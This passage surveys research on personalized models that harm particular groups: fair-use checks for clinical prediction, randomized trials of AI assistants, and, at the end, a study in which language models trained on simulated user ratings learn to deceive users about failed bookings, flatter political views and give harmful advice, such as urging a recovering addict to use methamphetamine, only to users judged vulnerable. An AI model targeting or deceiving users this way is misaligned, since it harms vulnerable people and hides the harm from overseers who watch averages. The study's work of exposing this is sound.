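| Everyone | 50 | 51 | 50 | 24 |

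The generic model cannot tell these patients apart, so it predicts the more common outcome, healthy, for all of them and gets the 50 ill patients wrong. The personalized model calculates a score, a + b·female + c·old, and predicts illness if the score is above zero. To get every group right, it would need

a > 0 (young men) and a + b + c > 0 (older women),

a + b < 0 (young women) and a + c < 0 (older men).

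Adding the two conditions on the first line gives 2a + b + c > 0, and adding those on the second gives 2a + b + c < 0. No coefficients satisfy both, so the model must misclassify at least one group. Because training minimizes total errors, it produces a model that misclassifies the smallest group. Total errors fall by more than half, but the model now misclassifies every young woman, though it previously classified them all correctly.

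### The fair-use conditions

Suriyakumar and colleagues call a model's use of group attributes fair if it meets two conditions. Let R_g(h₀) be the generic model's error rate for group g, and R_g(h_g) the personalized model's error rate when members of g report their group truthfully. R_g(h_g′) is the personalized model's error rate for the same people if they report belonging to group g′ instead. The conditions are

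R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀) for every group g (rationality),

R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′) for every pair of groups g and g′ (envy-freeness).

In the example, the personalized model fails both conditions for young women. The generic model would make no errors for them, and the personalized model would make none if they claimed to be older men. The personalized model meets both conditions for older men, although they gain nothing by reporting their sex and age.

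The conditions assume that people want accurate predictions, but a patient hoping for a transplant might prefer a model that overstates their risk. The conditions also apply to group averages, so a group can meet them while some of its members get worse predictions.

### How to run the check

A developer who already has a personalized model needs to train only one more, the generic version. The developer then runs both on patients whose data neither model has seen and compares their error rates within each group. To judge whether a difference could be chance, the paper uses a bootstrap test, which repeatedly redraws the test patients at random, with replacement, and recalculates the difference each time. For rationality the hypotheses are

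H₀: R_g(h₀) − R_g(h_g) ≥ 0, against H₁: R_g(h₀) − R_g(h_g) < 0,

and rejecting H₀ indicates that personalization harms the group. The paper prints these inequalities the wrong way round. A follow-up, Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, gives them correctly.

With m groups, there are m comparisons against the generic model and m(m − 1) between groups, or 36 for six groups. Suriyakumar and colleagues used a 10% significance threshold. At that level, six independent tests would have a 47% chance of producing at least one false alarm if personalization made no difference. The researchers recommend correcting for the number of tests, but it is unclear whether their published counts include the correction.

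### Results on six datasets

The study used six datasets, ranging from 181 patients to more than 21,000. The models had to detect sleep apnoea or heart disease, or predict death in intensive care. Two of the intensive care datasets covered patients who had had cardiogenic shock (a sudden failure of the heart to pump enough blood). For each dataset, the researchers trained logistic regressions, random forests and neural networks. They added the group attributes in three ways: one term per attribute, one term per combination of attributes, or a separate model for each group. They set aside 20% of patients for testing.

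The table shows test results for logistic regression. Gains are percentage-point reductions in the error rate, and "harmed" means the bootstrap test found a rationality violation.

| Task | One term per attribute: overall gain | Groups harmed | Separate models: overall gain | Worst group's gain | Groups harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnoea | −1.0 | 4 of 6 | +7.0 | −7.8 | 2 of 6 |
| Cardiogenic shock, eICU data | −0.4 | 2 of 4 | −0.9 | −8.6 | 2 of 4 |
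| Cardiogenic shock, MIMIC data | +0.3 | 0 of 4 | +2.2 | 0.0 | 0 of 4 |
| Heart disease | −1.3 | 1 of 4 | +2.6 | −8.4 | 1 of 4 |
| Death in intensive care, MIMIC data | −0.2 | 4 of 6 | +3.2 | −0.6 | 1 of 6 |
| Death in intensive care, SAPS data | 0.0 | 2 of 4 | +0.4 | −23.3 | 1 of 4 |

When models used one term per attribute, the usual approach in medicine, at least one group lost accuracy on five of the six datasets (the paper's text says four). But overall accuracy improved on only one dataset, so in most cases the harm was not hidden by a better average, and a developer who checked overall accuracy on new patients would have had no reason to personalize. Hidden harm was more common with separate models, which raised overall accuracy while harming a group on four datasets.

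Some of these losses were measured on very few people. The heart disease test sample has about 36 patients split across four groups, so a loss of 8.4 points corresponds to roughly one patient.

The paper also reports violations on five of six datasets for calibration (how closely predicted risks match actual rates) and AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it). The counts for AUC look wrong. The paper counted four violations when separate logistic regressions raised AUC in all four groups of the MIMIC cardiogenic shock data, but none when separate neural networks lowered AUC in all six apnoea groups. The test probably treated a higher AUC as worse, as it would a higher error rate.

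The neural network results are weak evidence. One network misclassified 54% of the SAPS patients, compared with 19% for logistic regression. Random forests with one term per attribute harmed at least one group on five datasets, but separate random forests did so only on the sleep apnoea and heart disease datasets, which are two of the three smallest.

Larger samples give firmer evidence of small harms. Joren and colleagues tested logistic regression with one term per attribute on a lung cancer dataset of 120,641 patients. The model harmed four of six groups, by at most 0.4 points.

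### Race and sex in a kidney model

Suriyakumar and colleagues also examined a model that predicts death among about 2,000 intensive care patients on continuous dialysis, with groups defined by sex and race. Adding one term for each attribute reduced overall error by 1.4 points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men recorded as neither Black nor white. Error for the latter group would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported any other race, which violates envy-freeness.

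Black women gained 3.5 points, but the model still misclassified 55.5% of them, which is worse than random guessing. A model trained only on Black women cut their error by about 33 points. All of these figures are uncertain because there were only about 400 test patients across six groups. The paper's text and table also give different ranges for the gains. The researchers recommend using race in a clinical model only where there is evidence that it helps.

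### Why personalization fails

One cause is that the model is too simple to capture the pattern in the data, as in the example with young women. A term for group membership, like the race term in the warfarin algorithms, shifts predictions for the whole group without changing the effect of any other trait.

Training on the average loss is another cause. In a second invented example, a personalized model can use only one of two diagnostic tests. The generic model makes 20 errors in a smaller group A and 20 in a larger group B. Using the first test leaves A at 20 errors and reduces B to 5, for a total of 25. Using the second reduces A to 10 and leaves B at 20, for a total of 30. The first test is chosen in training because it gives fewer total errors, so people in group A supply their data without getting more accurate predictions.

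Training also usually minimizes a smooth substitute for the number of errors, because that number is hard to minimize directly. One extreme patient can then make the model's predictions worse for the rest of the group.

A personalized model, which uses group attributes, can help every group in training and still harm one in use if the mix of patients changes. Suppose 5 of a group's 30 training patients are ill. A generic model, which ignores group attributes, predicts that everyone is ill and makes 25 errors on this group. The personalized model predicts that everyone in the group is healthy and makes 5. If the clinic later sees 30 ill and 25 healthy patients from the group, the personalized model makes 30 errors and the generic model makes 25.

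None of these causes lies in the group information itself. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) analyses ideal models, which predict the true probability of the outcome Y given their inputs. For people in group a with other traits X, the ideal personalized prediction is E[Y | X, A = a]. No other function of X has a lower mean squared error in that group, so the ideal generic model can't do better. Adding the group should improve predictions unless people with the same X have the same risk whatever their group, in which case the two models are equally good. In practice the harm comes from imperfect models and limited data, which is consistent with the small losses in the lung cancer data.

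Pfohl and colleagues also explain that comparing accuracy between groups can mislead, because even an ideal model makes more errors for groups whose outcomes are harder to predict. The generic apnoea model misclassified 38% of women under 30 and 11% of men over 60, but this alone doesn't show that a better model for young women was available. Comparing two models within the same group avoids this problem, but it cannot detect biased records. If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, a model that reproduces their diagnoses will look accurate.

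### Generic models, separate models and voluntary reporting

The simplest remedy is to give a harmed group the generic model's predictions. This removes the rationality violation if the developer has correctly identified who is harmed, and the clinic may no longer need to ask that group for its data.

Separate models are more flexible because they let every coefficient differ between groups. If each is the best model of its type for its group, they satisfy both fair-use conditions on the training data, but they may not on new patients because each is trained on fewer people. *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (2025) advises developers to consider separate models for racial groups if a single model loses too much accuracy for some of them, after weighing the ethics and feasibility.

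Joren and colleagues instead let patients choose what to report. They train a pool of models, some generic and some using one or more attributes, and assign the best one to each possible answer, including no answer. They then remove requests for information that doesn't measurably improve predictions. In the most elaborate version, patients decide whether to report one attribute at a time, after seeing the expected gain from each. In the SAPS data, HIV-positive patients over 30 see that giving their age would reduce error by 21.5 points. Those under 30 aren't asked for their age, because they would gain nothing.

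In simulations, this version had lower error than logistic regression with one term per attribute on all six datasets. Error fell from 29.1% to 24.3% for sleep apnoea, and from 21.4% to 10.2% for cardiogenic shock in the eICU data. Only one group across the datasets still had a significant loss. Most of the improvement came from having several models to choose from. A version that offered only the generic model and one personalized model reduced apnoea error only slightly, to 28.9%.

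The simulations assumed that patients report whatever is estimated to help them. Real patients may misunderstand the estimates or value their privacy more than the estimated benefit, and the researchers did not test the system on users. Voluntary reporting also makes later checks harder, because the clinic may not know the group of a patient who declined to report it.

Guessing a patient's missing attributes is worse than using a generic model. In the eICU data, using the wrong group's predictions could add 4.6 points of error for some patients. Even a correct guess doesn't help patients for whom the generic model was already better.

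### How many patients it takes to verify a gain for every group

All these remedies depend on knowing which groups gain, and that can require a very large sample. Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, define the benefit of personalization as the smallest gain in any group:

γ = min over g of [R_g(h₀) − R_g(h_g)].

A developer wants to distinguish a model with γ ≤ 0, where at least one group gains nothing or loses, from one with γ ≥ ε, where every group gains at least ε. A test can fail by approving the first kind or rejecting the second. Its probability of error is the average of those two failure rates, so random guessing has a 50% probability of error.

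Splitting people by k yes-or-no attributes creates 2^k groups, so each additional attribute halves the average group size. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated that data on 50,000 people are enough to check for a gain of one percentage point with at most three attributes. With 19 attributes, they found that even data on all 8 billion people alive would not be enough. But their formula gives a 97% probability of error in that case, which can't be right for the best possible test, since random guessing has only a 50% probability of error.

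Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, derived a bound that never exceeds 50%. If v is the highest probability of error the developer will accept, each of the 2^k equal-sized groups must contain at least

m = ln(1 + 4 · 2^k · (1 − 2v)²) / ln(1 + ε²)

people. Take two attributes, a gain of one point (ε = 0.01) and v = 25%, which is halfway between a perfect test and guessing. Then m = ln 5 / ln 1.0001 ≈ 16,100 people per group, or 64,400 in total. The requirement rises quickly with the number of attributes:

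| Yes-or-no attributes | Groups | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11,000 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 16,100 | 64,400 |
| 3 | 8 | 22,000 | 176,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 69,300 | 71 million |
| 17 | 131,072 | 118,000 | 15 billion |

By this formula, 50,000 people are too few for even two attributes. Verifying larger gains requires far fewer people, about 2,600 in total for a gain of five points with two attributes.

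The formula describes a worst case in which exactly one of the two models is right about each patient. Real models trained on similar data usually agree about most patients. If exactly one model is right for only a tenth of patients, the same calculation gives about 1,600 people per group instead of 16,100. Both figures are minimums, and reaching them doesn't guarantee that a reliable test exists.

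Cornelis and colleagues applied their bound to a model that predicts whether patients will stay in intensive care for more than three days. Adding age and race improved accuracy by 0.26 percentage points among 13,337 test patients. Accuracy rose by 0.63 points for white patients over 45 but fell by 2.16 points for non-white patients under 45, which is about 15 extra errors among 696 people. The researchers wanted to verify that every group gained at least 0.2 points, but under their bound, any test of this would have more than a 40% chance of error.

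The same data can still provide some evidence of harm to a particular group. If one model was right and the other wrong for a tenth of the 696 younger non-white patients, the standard error of their loss would be about 1.2 points, and the loss would be 1.8 standard errors from zero. That is suggestive but not conclusive, especially because this group was picked out as the worst of four.

The type of prediction also matters. When the researchers predicted the length of stay itself instead of a yes-or-no answer, all four groups gained. The lower bound on the probability of error was under 5%, so it did not rule out a reliable test.

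*A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (2026) describes a way to check whether a personalized treatment rule improves the average outcome compared with giving everyone the same intervention. A positive result does not show that every group benefits. The fair-use check examines each group, but only groups the developer has named. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) proposes searching the data for groups in which a clinical model performs differently, which could reveal groups the developer had not thought to name.

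## An AI business adviser in Kenya and other randomised trials of AI assistants

A clinical model can harm a group by giving it worse predictions, but an AI assistant can harm some users even if it gives everyone similar advice, because users decide which parts to follow. This may have happened in a field experiment in Kenya, where an AI business adviser made no detectable difference on average, but businesses that were already doing poorly did worse with it.

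### The Kenyan trial

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 owners of small businesses such as poultry farms, fast-food joints and internet cafés. The median owner was 26 and had run the business for a year. The researchers randomly gave 322 owners free use of a WhatsApp adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023 and now several generations old. The other 318 got business guides from the International Labour Organization. Hardly anyone mentioned the guides when describing changes to their business, so the control group in effect had no help.

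The outcome was an index of weekly and monthly revenue and profit, which owners reported in four surveys over the next two months. The researchers had registered a plan to compare businesses whose index before the trial was above the median with those below it.

| Businesses | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|
| Below the median | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −8% |
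| Above the median | +0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38) | +15% |
| All | +0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) | none detected |

The two halves are the same size, so the overall effect is simply the mean of −0.09 and 0.19.

These figures come from the 2024 working paper. The latest version, published in *Management Science* as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss for weaker businesses at nearly 10% and reports only that stronger ones "may have benefited by over 15%". The estimated gap between the two effects has shrunk over time, from 0.27 standard deviations in the 2024 paper to nearly 0.25 in another preprint, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, and over 0.20 in the published version. The 2024 paper gives the gap an interval of −0.06 to 0.48, which includes zero even though P = 0.013. The minus sign is probably a misprint,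 since an interval of 0.06 to 0.48 would be centred on the estimate of 0.27.

The harm is better established than the benefit. In the published appendix, Otis and colleagues correct their main P values for multiple testing, which gives 0.02 for the weaker businesses' loss, 0.09 for the stronger businesses' gain and 0.02 for the gap between them. The two halves contain equally many businesses, but the estimate for the weaker half is more precise, with a standard error of about 0.03 against 0.10 for the stronger half, because revenue and profit vary less among businesses that earn little. If the weaker half's outcomes had varied as much as the stronger half's, the trial would have had little chance of detecting a loss of 0.09.

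The spread of profits gives a rough check on whether the adviser affected owners differently. If it had changed every business's profit by the same amount, the spread would have stayed similar in the two groups. Before the trial, the standard deviation of monthly profit was about 23,800 Kenyan shillings in the group that would get the adviser and 23,000 in the control group. Afterwards it was 34,100 in the adviser group and 27,900 in the control group, while mean profits differed by only 300 shillings. A few very successful owners could account for much of the difference in spread. This difference is evidence of unequal effects, but it does not show that the adviser harmed anyone, because the spread would also widen if strong businesses gained and nobody lost.

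If monthly profit fell by the same 0.09 standard deviations as the index, the loss was about 2,500 shillings a month, or 10% of the average control business's profit. Weaker businesses earned less than that average, so their proportional loss may have been larger than the published figure.

The choice of scale mattered here, as it did in the medical trials. The results were weakest with a transformation that works much like a logarithm. Otis and colleagues argue that this transformation was inappropriate for their index because it exaggerates differences between businesses with revenues near zero. Their other checks gave a similar pattern, and the gap was 0.23 (0.02 to 0.42) in the most conservative one.

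The 2024 paper also used machine learning to estimate conditional average treatment effects (CATEs) from many traits, much as causal forests do. Among owners with below-median predicted effects, the adviser lowered performance by 0.27 standard deviations (0.12 to 0.43). Among the rest, it raised performance by 0.35 (0.14 to 0.56). Strong businesses were far more common in the second group, but neither the owner's gender nor earlier use of ChatGPT distinguished the two groups. The published appendix has no section on this analysis, so the preregistered comparison remains the main evidence.

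On the 2024 estimates, a treatment rule that gave the adviser only to stronger businesses would have a value of 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095, almost twice the 0.05 from giving it to everyone, and would spare the weaker businesses a loss. But it would also withhold help from the people the adviser was meant for, so it matters why their businesses did worse with it.

### Why similar advice had opposite effects

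The adviser's instructions told it to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions, and the average owner received about two dozen. Otis and colleagues first checked whether weaker and stronger owners had asked for different things. The median owner in each group sent about nine messages. A model trained to identify an owner's group from the questions was right 49% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the more common group. It did no better with the adviser's answers.

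Stronger and weaker owners then did different things. In surveys, stronger owners described changes specific to their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. Weaker owners were more likely to mention discounts and advertising, which cost money and reduce profits if they don't bring in enough customers. The researchers conclude that stronger owners were better at picking out the suggestions that suited them. Owners had been told at the start of the trial that the adviser could be wrong and that they should think carefully about what to implement, but this warning evidently wasn't enough to prevent the difference.

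This explanation is plausible but much less secure than the effects themselves. The published appendix gives the share of owners who mentioned discounts or advertising:

| Businesses | Without the adviser | With the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 41% | 53% |
| Stronger | 55% | 50% |

Stronger owners without the adviser mentioned discounts and advertising slightly more often than weaker owners who had it. These tactics therefore can't be bad for business in general. The explanation only holds if they were wrong for these weaker businesses, which the text analysis doesn't test. Otis and colleagues had also planned seven survey measures of possible mechanisms, including management practices, time management and innovation. None showed a significant effect after correction for multiple tests.

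In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues attributed the losses to weaker owners seeking help with harder tasks, but in later versions they found no meaningful difference between what weaker and stronger owners asked.

If users' choices caused the harm, a better model might not remove it, because owners would still have to choose among its suggestions, even if it might offer fewer bad ones. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise to benefit from AI advice, and that adding human coaches might help. INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026) describes a study that also supports a role for judgement. It found that the gains from AI depend on how well workers know their own strengths and limits, as well as on their ability.

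### Alibaba's customer service agents

Most earlier trials found that AI helped weaker workers more than stronger ones. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernandez Meijide and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that AI narrowed the productivity gap between people with more and less education. These trials mostly set a defined task, such as writing a press release, where a worker can use the AI's answer almost unchanged. Running a business also involves choosing which tasks to work on.

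Customer service is closer to the first kind of work. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 5,940 first-year customer service agents at the online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 of them, chosen at random, had an assistant based on Alibaba's Qwen language models. It suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which the agent could send, edit or ignore.

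On average, access to the assistant reduced the time taken to identify the problem by 7.9% and raised customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. It did not change how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. The researchers then divided agents into fifths by their customer ratings in the previous four weeks:

| Agents' earlier ratings | Time to identify the problem | Customer rating | Share of dissatisfied customers |
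|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.4% | +0.81 | −21.5 points |
| Second | −10.4% | +0.19 | −5.1 points |
| Middle | −10.9% | +0.08 | −2.1 points |
| Fourth | −7.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Highest fifth | −3.9% | −0.28 | +7.0 points |

All five groups identified problems faster, but ratings rose for the worst-rated agents and fell for the best-rated. Repeat contacts rose by 0.9 points for the best-rated agents and did not change clearly for the others. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted how the best agents worked. Agents handle several chats at once. When the best agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly in its later stages.

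The rating effects look too large to be real. Agents in the lowest fifth used the suggestions in 39% of their chats, so an average gain of 0.81 implies a gain of about 2 points in the chats where they used them. A suggested diagnosis and next step would have to raise these agents' ratings from 2.2 to about 4.3 in those chats, above the best agents' starting average of 4.0.

Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. Some agents are in the lowest fifth partly because they had an unlucky month, and their ratings will tend to rise the next month with or without an assistant. Ratings in the highest fifth will tend to fall. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the change among control agents in the same fifth, whose ratings should shift by the same amount through regression to the mean.

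The published averages suggest that this did not happen. Among agents with the assistant, ratings in the lowest fifth rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98. The estimated effect is 0.81, which implies that control agents' ratings in that fifth barely changed. In the highest fifth, ratings fell by 0.16 among agents with the assistant and the estimated effect is −0.28, which implies that control agents' ratings rose by 0.12. Regression to the mean would instead have raised control agents' ratings in the lowest fifth and lowered them in the highest.

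The discrepancy may arise because the analysis compared each fifth with the whole control group. Ni and colleagues' main equations adjust for the day in the same way for all agents, and using that adjustment in the subgroup analysis would produce this comparison. The averages may also weight agents differently from the regressions, which could explain part of the discrepancy. A simple check would be to compare agents with and without the assistant within each fifth, using only the trial weeks, since randomization made the two groups alike beforehand.

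Until someone does this, both the harm to the best agents and the size of the gain for the worst are doubtful. The finding that agents identified problems faster is more reliable, because the researchers sorted agents by rating rather than speed, and all five groups got faster.

### Students who lost their AI tutor

In Kenya the harm fell on one group of users. An assistant can also help people while they use it but leave them worse off afterwards. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested two GPT-4 maths tutors with nearly a thousand high school students. One worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other was instructed to protect learning, for example by giving hints instead of answers.

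Students' grades on practice problems were 48% higher with the ordinary version and 127% higher with the protective one than without AI. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while the protective version largely avoided this loss. A school that judged the ordinary tutor by practice grades would have seen a large benefit. That average would have been misleading because it measured the wrong outcome, so splitting the practice grades by type of student would not have corrected it.

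### Loneliness and personalized advice

Chatbots that people talk to about their lives could cause psychological harm, which may affect only a few users. Two trials have studied psychological outcomes over days or weeks.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned how each person interacted with it (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and what they talked about (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked).

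People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end of the study, socialized less and depended on it more. But the researchers did not randomize time. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and their averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might feel lonelier and talk to the chatbot more as a result. The trial also doesn't show whether using a chatbot makes people lonelier than not using one, because every participant had one.

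Adjusting for time spent with the chatbot also weakens the randomized comparisons. With that adjustment, people using either voice were slightly less lonely than people using text, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. But the type of chatbot affected how long people talked, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice. Six minutes was typical for the engaging voice but unusually long for text, so comparing people who spent the same amount of time undoes some of the balance that randomization created. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, regardless of time spent, would avoid this.

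Fang and colleagues also looked for traits that predicted bad outcomes. People who were lonely at the start tended to be lonely at the end, and people who form stronger emotional attachments tended to end up lonelier. We may be able to use these traits to identify people who need attention, but not to tell whom the chatbot harmed, because a trait can predict the outcome without changing the chatbot's effect, as with age in the causal tree example.

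More recently, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested personalization by randomly assigning 992 people to one of three versions of a language model. They discussed relationships with it for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The first version kept nothing between conversations, the second received summaries of earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a questionnaire. People's sense of closeness to the model and their view of its competence changed mainly with repeated use, not because of personalization. Personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information.

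The researchers randomized only the type of personalization. Everyone used a model for five days, so the changes attributed to repeated use are differences in the same people over time. Answering the same questions every day might have caused some of these changes.

Neither trial was likely to detect serious harm to a small group. Suppose that 5% of people are vulnerable and a recorded trait identifies them. The loneliness trial would have about 16 such people in each of the text, neutral-voice and engaging-voice groups. A comparison of two groups of 16 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about one standard deviation, which is very large for a psychological outcome.

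If no recorded trait identifies the vulnerable people, a trial can detect the harm only in the average. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per version, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations. If personalization made 10% of people worse off by a full standard deviation and didn't affect the rest, the average would worsen by 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting that would take nine times as many people, or about 3,400 per version.

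Dropout can also hide harm in a trial. Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who missed a daily session, and their 4,960 conversations are exactly five for each of the 992 participants. Anyone who found the conversations upsetting and quit is therefore missing from the results.

### An audit with 252 comparisons

An auditor who uses simulated users can create as many of each kind as needed. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of this kind on the social network X. The researchers wrote 14 personas, each with demographic traits and political views, and gave each persona 80 accounts. GPT-4o operated the accounts, deciding from the persona's description whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The accounts ran for 24 days in November 2024, starting on the day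 of the US presidential election.

For each persona, 20 accounts had a matching profile. Another 20 signalled a different age to X, 20 a different gender and 20 a different location. GPT-4o used the original description for all of them, so any systematic difference in what the accounts saw should come from X's response to the profile. The researchers measured six features of the posts, including how many were toxic, political or right-leaning, and compared X's algorithmic feed with its chronological one.

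Changing the age, gender or location had almost no effect on average across the personas. Separate estimates for each persona gave 14 × 3 × 6 = 252 effects, of which 26 were significant at the 5% level. If these changes had no effect for any persona, about 13 would be significant by chance. Around half of the 26 may therefore be false alarms, but we can't tell which ones from the count.

The count is also hard to interpret because the 252 tests are not independent. If they were, 26 significant results would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But a right-leaning post is also a political one, and all three comparisons for a persona use the same 20 baseline accounts, so one unusual set of baseline accounts could produce several significant results at once. Counting also discards information, because it treats an effect that just misses significance the same as an effect of zero.

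A joint test asks a single question: are the effects more spread out than they would be if all personas had the same true effect? For one signal and one outcome, a simple version calculates

Q = Σ (τ̂ₚ − τ̄)² / sₚ²,

where τ̂ₚ is the estimated effect for persona p, sₚ is its standard error and τ̄ is the precision-weighted mean of the 14 estimates. If the true effects are equal and the estimates independent, Q averages 13 and exceeds 22.4 only 5% of the time. Suppose that seven personas have effects 1.5 standard errors above zero and seven have effects 1.5 below, all with equal standard errors. None is significant by itself and the mean is zero, but Q = 14 × 1.5² = 31.5, which would happen by chance about three times in a thousand. Fuller versions also allow for correlations between the estimates.

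Morosini and colleagues' joint tests rejected the hypothesis of equal effects across personas for all six outcomes. Compared with the count, this is better evidence that X responds differently to different kinds of user, and that the pooled effects are near zero partly because opposite effects cancel out. The tests don't identify which personas are affected.

Both the count and the joint tests rely on accurate standard errors. If the reported standard errors were 17% too small, about 26 of the 252 effects would appear significant even if X ignored the signals. With only 20 accounts in each group, the standard errors could plausibly be off by that much, so repeating the audit with new accounts would be a useful check.

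The audit also measured exposure to posts, not harm. More political content may bother some people and suit others, and the accounts were not people whose wellbeing could be measured.

### Experiments in ordinary use

Chatbot companies have far more users than any of these trials had participants. Even a group that makes up 1% of users would supply 10,000 of every million conversations. But ordinary usage data are not randomized. People who ask for help with homework get more factual answers than people who ask about relationships, and they may also use the chatbot more for reasons unrelated to those answers.

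Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose using the randomness already present in chatbots to measure how their answers affect users. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question could have received a different answer. For each question, the company running the chatbot would record the answer the user saw, another answer the model could have given, and the relative probability of the two. If one answer is friendly and the other is not, chance decided which one the user got, with known odds. The company could then estimate the effect of friendlier answers by weighting users' later behaviour by those odds, even if it knows nothing about the users.

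The method estimates the effect of friendly answers as the model writes them, so if those answers also tend to be longer, the estimate includes the effect of length. The method also compares one answer with another, so it can't show whether people would be better off without the chatbot. A company could run the analysis separately for different groups of users, but the result would depend on the outcome it recorded. The paper's main example of an outcome is engagement, which could rise among users who are becoming too dependent on the chatbot.

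## A chatbot trained on simulated user feedback

A company can use its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train a chatbot as well as to evaluate it. These ratings are free and come from the people the chatbot is meant to serve. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In one experiment, only 2% of these users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognize them and give them harmful advice, while still advising everyone else properly.

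### Simulated users and their ratings

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters and had already been through safety training. The researchers put it in four settings where they expected ratings to reward bad behaviour:

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user describes a problem such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit |
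| Booking | A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error the user can't see | To pretend the booking had worked, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | A user asks about a political topic | To agree, however extreme the user's views |

In these first runs, every user rewarded the bad behaviour. This assumption is least realistic for therapy, where many people would prefer a hard truth, so the researchers then split the therapy users into two kinds.

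Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the roughly 128,000 opening situations used across all settings. Each therapy situation contained a message from the patient and the chatbot's notes from earlier sessions, covering age, job, history and character. The notes implied that vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.

A separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct (GPT-4o-mini in the advice setting) played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The simulated user's instructions depended on the kind of user. In conversations about overspending, a vulnerable user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, and any other user wanted the chatbot to advise against it. The researchers scored each answer by its average rating, Σ k · P(k), where P(k) is the probability the rating model gave to the score k, because this distinguishes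 between answers more finely than a single rating.

### The training loop

Training repeated four steps:

1. The current model talks to thousands of simulated users, each in a new situation.
2. The rating model scores the answers.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations get a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs down. Out of 160 conversations, that makes ten of each.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes answers like the first ten more likely and answers like the other ten less likely.

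The researchers ran the loop until ratings stopped rising, then examined the highest-rated version because a company would probably choose it. The loop includes no instruction to distinguish between users. The model has to produce a slightly more encouraging answer by chance, and high ratings then reinforce it.

Step 3 can overrepresent a small group. If it selects from all conversations together, as in the paper's pseudocode, 6.25% of them become thumbs-up examples. Vulnerable users who make up 2% of conversations could then supply almost a third of those examples if they gave the highest ratings.

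### Targeting with 2% of users vulnerable

Williams and colleagues varied the share of vulnerable therapy users, lowering it to as little as 2%. At 2%, the model gave vulnerable users harmful answers about as often as when such users were far more common, and it still answered the others appropriately.

To test how much this depended on the notes, the researchers gave a model trained with 10% vulnerable users two versions of the same patient's case, differing only in the notes. The patient was a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was tempted to take a little to get through the week. When the notes described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, the model warned him about relapse and suggested exercise or meditation. When the notes described him as over-dependent on the therapist, the model told him to take the drug.

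A company watching averages would probably miss this, because the other 98% of users still get appropriate answers and the mean rating goes up.

### Why maximizing ratings leads to targeting

Suppose users rate the two kinds of answer as follows (the numbers are invented):

| User | Honest advice | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 2 |
| Vulnerable | 4 | 9 |

With 2% of users vulnerable, the mean ratings are

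honest with everyone: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 7.92,

encouraging to everyone: 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14,

encouraging only to vulnerable users: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02.

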